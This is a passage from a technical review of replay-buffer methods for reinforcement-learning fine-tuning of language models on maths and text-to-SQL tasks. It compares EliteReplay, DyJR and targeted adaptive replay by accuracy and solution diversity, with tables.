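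On MathIR, however, the same penalty held pass@8 to 20.7%, while Re:Dr reached 81.6%. Diversity was low with both methods, at 0.10 for the penalty and 0.04 for Re:Dr. A KL penalty can preserve only the variety the starting model has, and it also preserves that model's mistakes.

Replay can preserve only solutions that sampling has already found. The theory behind Re:Max guarantees that a stored mode keeps some probability, assuming a fixed buffer and a separate logit for each mode, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will discover new modes.

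Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) address this in *EliteReplay* by searching for alternative solutions before training. They ask the starting model to solve a problem using a specified approach, check the result, and store at most one correct solution for each combination of approach and structure. The search favours approaches not yet in the store, which simple sampling may rarely produce. They then train the model with GRPO, replaying the stored solutions at a low weight.

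They tested this on turning questions into database queries. On the BIRD benchmark, their model and one trained with MaxRL had similar pass@128 scores (74.8% and 73.7%), but their model gave 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question, compared with 6.2 for MaxRL. Their model also kept 62% of the starting model's correct strategies, while the other methods kept 34 to 39%.

### When a strict filter starves the buffer

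A buffer also needs enough successes to draw on. *DyJR* (2026) stores correct answers from the last eight training steps and uses them as a reference for the current policy, without giving them a second reward. For each token, let *u* be its current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. The penalty is

u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)

This is zero when the probability hasn't changed and positive when it has risen or fallen. It is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Gangwani and colleagues used to keep their agents different from one another.

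The researchers compared two rules for admitting answers to the buffer. The strict rule accepted correct answers only from perfect groups, in which the model had answered the same question correctly eight times out of eight. The training problems had been chosen to have a success rate of at most 37.5%, and at that rate only about one group in 2,600 is perfect. The looser rule accepted correct answers from perfect groups first, then from groups with seven correct answers, and so on until it reached a quota.

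A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 34.1% on six sets of maths problems with the looser rule and 30.4% with the strict rule, which was barely above GRPO's 29.8%. RLEP reached 31.8% and ExGRPO 32.6%. The strict rule's score comes from one run, while the other four are averages of three runs. With ordinary reward-based replay in place of the penalty, the looser rule also raised the average, from 30.1% to 32.6%.

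The best age limit depended on how many answers the filter admitted. Keeping answers for 32 steps instead of eight raised the strict rule's score to 31.3%, probably because it otherwise had almost no successes to replay. The same change lowered the looser rule's score to 31.7%. A designer who uses a stricter filter may therefore have to keep older data, even though freshness was one reason for filtering.

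The researchers also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to sort 16 solutions to each of 50 maths problems by strategy. The starting model used at least two strategies on 78% of the problems, the GRPO model on 12% and the *DyJR* model on 58%. These figures include coherent strategies that led to wrong answers, so they don't measure how many correct alternatives each model kept.

### Replaying only what training has suppressed

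Even a varied buffer can limit a model's improvement if the model imitates it constantly. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed targeted adaptive replay, which trains on a stored answer only if the current model is less likely to produce it than the starting model was. For each training problem, the starting model generates 128 answers, and the system keeps up to three correct ones that differ as much as possible. If *b* is the average drop in log-probability per token, the stored answer's weight is 1 − exp(−b), or zero if *b* is negative. Within an answer, the update concentrates on the tokens that have lost the most probability.

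The table compares this with plain imitation and the *DyJR* penalty by how strongly each would push up the log-probability of a stored one-token answer, before applying the method's overall replay weight.

| Current probability compared with the original | Plain imitation | DyJR | Targeted adaptive replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | +1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| The same | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | +1 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
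| One-tenth | +1 | +0.17 | +0.90 |
| One-hundredth | +1 | +0.04 | +0.99 |

Plain imitation keeps raising an answer's probability even when the model is not at risk of losing it. The DyJR penalty weakens once an answer has almost disappeared, so it relies on recent examples that the model can still produce. Targeted replay gets stronger as an answer becomes rarer.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of maths problems. The table gives results for the larger model. Equation variety is the number of different equations in eight answers divided by the total number of equations.

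| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | Equation variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 59.9% | 0.482 |
| GRPO | 37.9% | 60.2% | 0.401 |
| GRPO with constant imitation | 37.6% | 59.3% | 0.439 |
| GRPO with targeted replay | 41.2% | 61.1% | 0.435 |

Constant imitation preserved slightly more variety than targeted replay, but the model learned less. Replaying every stored answer at full strength, while keeping the token weights, raised equation variety to 0.476 and lowered pass@1 to 38.5%. The variety came largely from the model staying close to its starting point throughout training. Switching replay to full strength as soon as an answer became even slightly less likely had much the same effect.

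Targeted replay made only 0 to 4% of the starting model's correct solutions at least ten times less likely, including solutions that were not in the buffer. The evidence that it improves accuracy is weaker. Half of the 3.3-point gain in pass@1 over GRPO comes from the AMC 2023 problems, where one extra correct answer adds 2.5 points. For the smaller model, the gain was only 0.1 points.
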